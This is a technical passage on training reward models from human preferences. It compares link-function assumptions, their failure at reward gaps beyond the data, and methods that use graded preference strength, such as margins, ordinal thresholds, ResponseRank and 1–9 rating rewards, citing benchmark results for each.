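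The experiments used an average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. With the largest shift in the synthetic test, judges choose the better response only 56 percent of the time at a gap of 1 but 94 percent at a gap of 2. Kallus ran this test 1,000 times with 1,000 comparisons each. Without a shift, all the methods performed well. As the shift grew, DPO and ranking got worse, orthogonalizing stayed best, and profiling was steady at a lower level. Kallus attributes ranking's decline to its logistic loss.

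A small language-model test used Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts, with an existing reward model as the true reward. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from the logistic. Ranking was the most stable alternative, and the two methods that estimate the link were noisier. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because the test had only four repetitions.

These are rare tests in which only the true link varied, and they show that a wrong link can lower the true reward. They don't test a heavy-tailed link, because the shifted curves differ from the logistic mainly at small and moderate gaps, and their upset rates still fall exponentially at large ones. The language-model test had a KL budget of 0.5 nats, roughly that of best-of-3, which is too small to show much about over-optimization.

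Estimating the link adds work to training. The language-model version of profiling refits its curve every 50 steps, and orthogonalizing keeps up to 4,096 recent comparisons in memory. Both mix in 5 percent of a logistic link to keep training stable. Orthogonalizing can learn rewards with the wrong sign, so it needs a final sign check.

#### Gaps larger than any in the data

An estimated link describes only the range of reward gaps in the comparisons. If the largest gap is 3 and the link reaches 97 percent there, the preference rate at a gap of 6 could be anything from 97 to 100 percent, because any increasing curve in that range fits the comparisons equally well.

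The gap between two responses' indices may still be known. If A's index is 3 above B's and B's is 3 above C's, then A's is 6 above C's, whatever the link's shape at a gap of 6. KL-penalized training needs this gap, not the win probability. No chain of comparisons reaches a response better than all those compared, so its index depends on how the network generalizes.

Estimates are also imprecise near the edge of the data. If the true preference rate is 99 percent, 50 comparisons will contain no upsets 61 percent of the time. A profiled curve can then rise to 100 percent and stay flat, and a flat curve provides no basis for training the policy to favor one large gap over another. A fixed link would determine those gaps, but only by assumption.

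### Collecting preference strength

A judge who says one answer is "much better" provides information that a choice alone does not. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two responses on five-point scales, then say whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Most pairs had at least three usable annotations.

They trained several reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression model predicted the helpfulness rating by minimizing squared error, which requires no link. The Bradley-Terry models used either the ordinary logistic loss or one of two versions that include the preference strength m, which ranges from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin version subtracts m from the reward gap inside the loss, and the scaled version multiplies the loss by m. The table gives accuracy on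 RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs.

| Training method | From scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons were similarly accurate, and combining the two kinds of data worked best. Like other accuracy figures, these results provide no evidence about the size of the reward gaps.

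In the gradient-flow calculation for a single label, after long training, the reward gap for a "much better" pair is larger than the gap for a "slightly better" pair by log 3, or about 1.1 points, with the scaled loss and by 2 points with the margin loss. The gap within each pair keeps growing under both losses.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the margins instead of setting them by hand. Their model uses thresholds to divide the range of reward gaps into categories. An annotator perceives the gap with logistic noise and reports the category it falls in, so the probability of an answer at or below level k is the logistic function of threshold k minus the gap. The model still assumes a logistic link, but the graded answers constrain the size of the gaps as well as their direction.

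The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. It predicted the exact strength category for 29.7 percent of test pairs and came within one category for 72.5 percent. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with margins, scaling or soft labels, and the best results were 16.1 percent exact and 48.7 percent within one category. These rewards therefore didn't fully recover preference strength, even though their training had used some information about it.

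They also report that when the model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average reward gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of that reduction may come from a difference in reward scale. They prove that, without a penalty, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds together lowers the loss whenever every answer falls in the right category. Their penalty on the thresholds therefore helps set the scale. Dividing each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs would give a fairer comparison.

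#### Using only the order of strengths

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of preference strengths rather than their numerical values. It sorts comparisons into groups in which a strength signal should mean the same thing, such as all comparisons by one annotator. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item at the end. Each comparison has a reward gap u, the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and the artificial item has a gap of zero. The reward model is trained to make this ranking likely under a model that fills the ranking from the top, choosing each item from those remaining with probability proportional to exp(u). For a group with only one comparison, the ranking has probability exp(u)/(exp(u) + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

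In simulations that used response times as the signal of preference strength, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83 percent of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model. Real annotations helped less. On MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair, ranking pairs by annotator agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. Ranking them by stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions.

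Agreement among four annotators is a rough preference rate, and a unanimous pair would have an infinite reward gap under the usual inverse links. ResponseRank avoids this problem by using only the order of the pairs by agreement. Measuring agreement requires several judgments per pair, and the same budget could cover four times as many pairs with one judgment each. The method also still makes assumptions, because its ranking formula has the same exponential form as the logistic link.

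#### Rewards on a scale from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a language model assign probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9 for each response, and uses the average rating under those probabilities as the reward. Training maximizes the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. This still pushes preferred responses toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1, but the reward gap between two responses cannot exceed 8.

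Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The researchers also labeled responses as bad, normal or good and trained the model to place them in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. This cut its calibration error for the three levels from 10.6 to 5.2 percent but changed overall benchmark accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.7 points. The researchers suspect errors in the general-purpose quality labels, which were mostly AI-generated and lightly corrected by humans. Careful human labels for role-playing conversations gave clearer gains.

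#### The units of a rating scale

Rating scales avoid the link's assumption about units, but a regression on ratings introduces another by treating the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Annotators only indicate that a higher rating is better. Replacing the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 keeps that order but doubles the third step and quadruples the fourth.

The choice of values can even change which response ranks higher. If two raters give one response 4 and 4 and another 5 and 2, the first has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. With the new values, the second has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. Learned thresholds reduce this problem. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one level, RewardBench accuracy barely changed, even when they shifted every label. The spacing of their thresholds still depends on the logistic noise model.

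Stated strength and agreement among judges may also measure different things. If one answer has a small spelling mistake, every judge might prefer the other but rate it only slightly better. The preference rate would then imply a large reward gap, while the rating would imply a small one. Developers have to decide which measure the policy should be trained to maximize.

Unlike graded comparisons, individual ratings can place groups of responses on a common scale even if judges never compare responses across the groups. But coarse scales miss differences that judges can see. When two responses in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.
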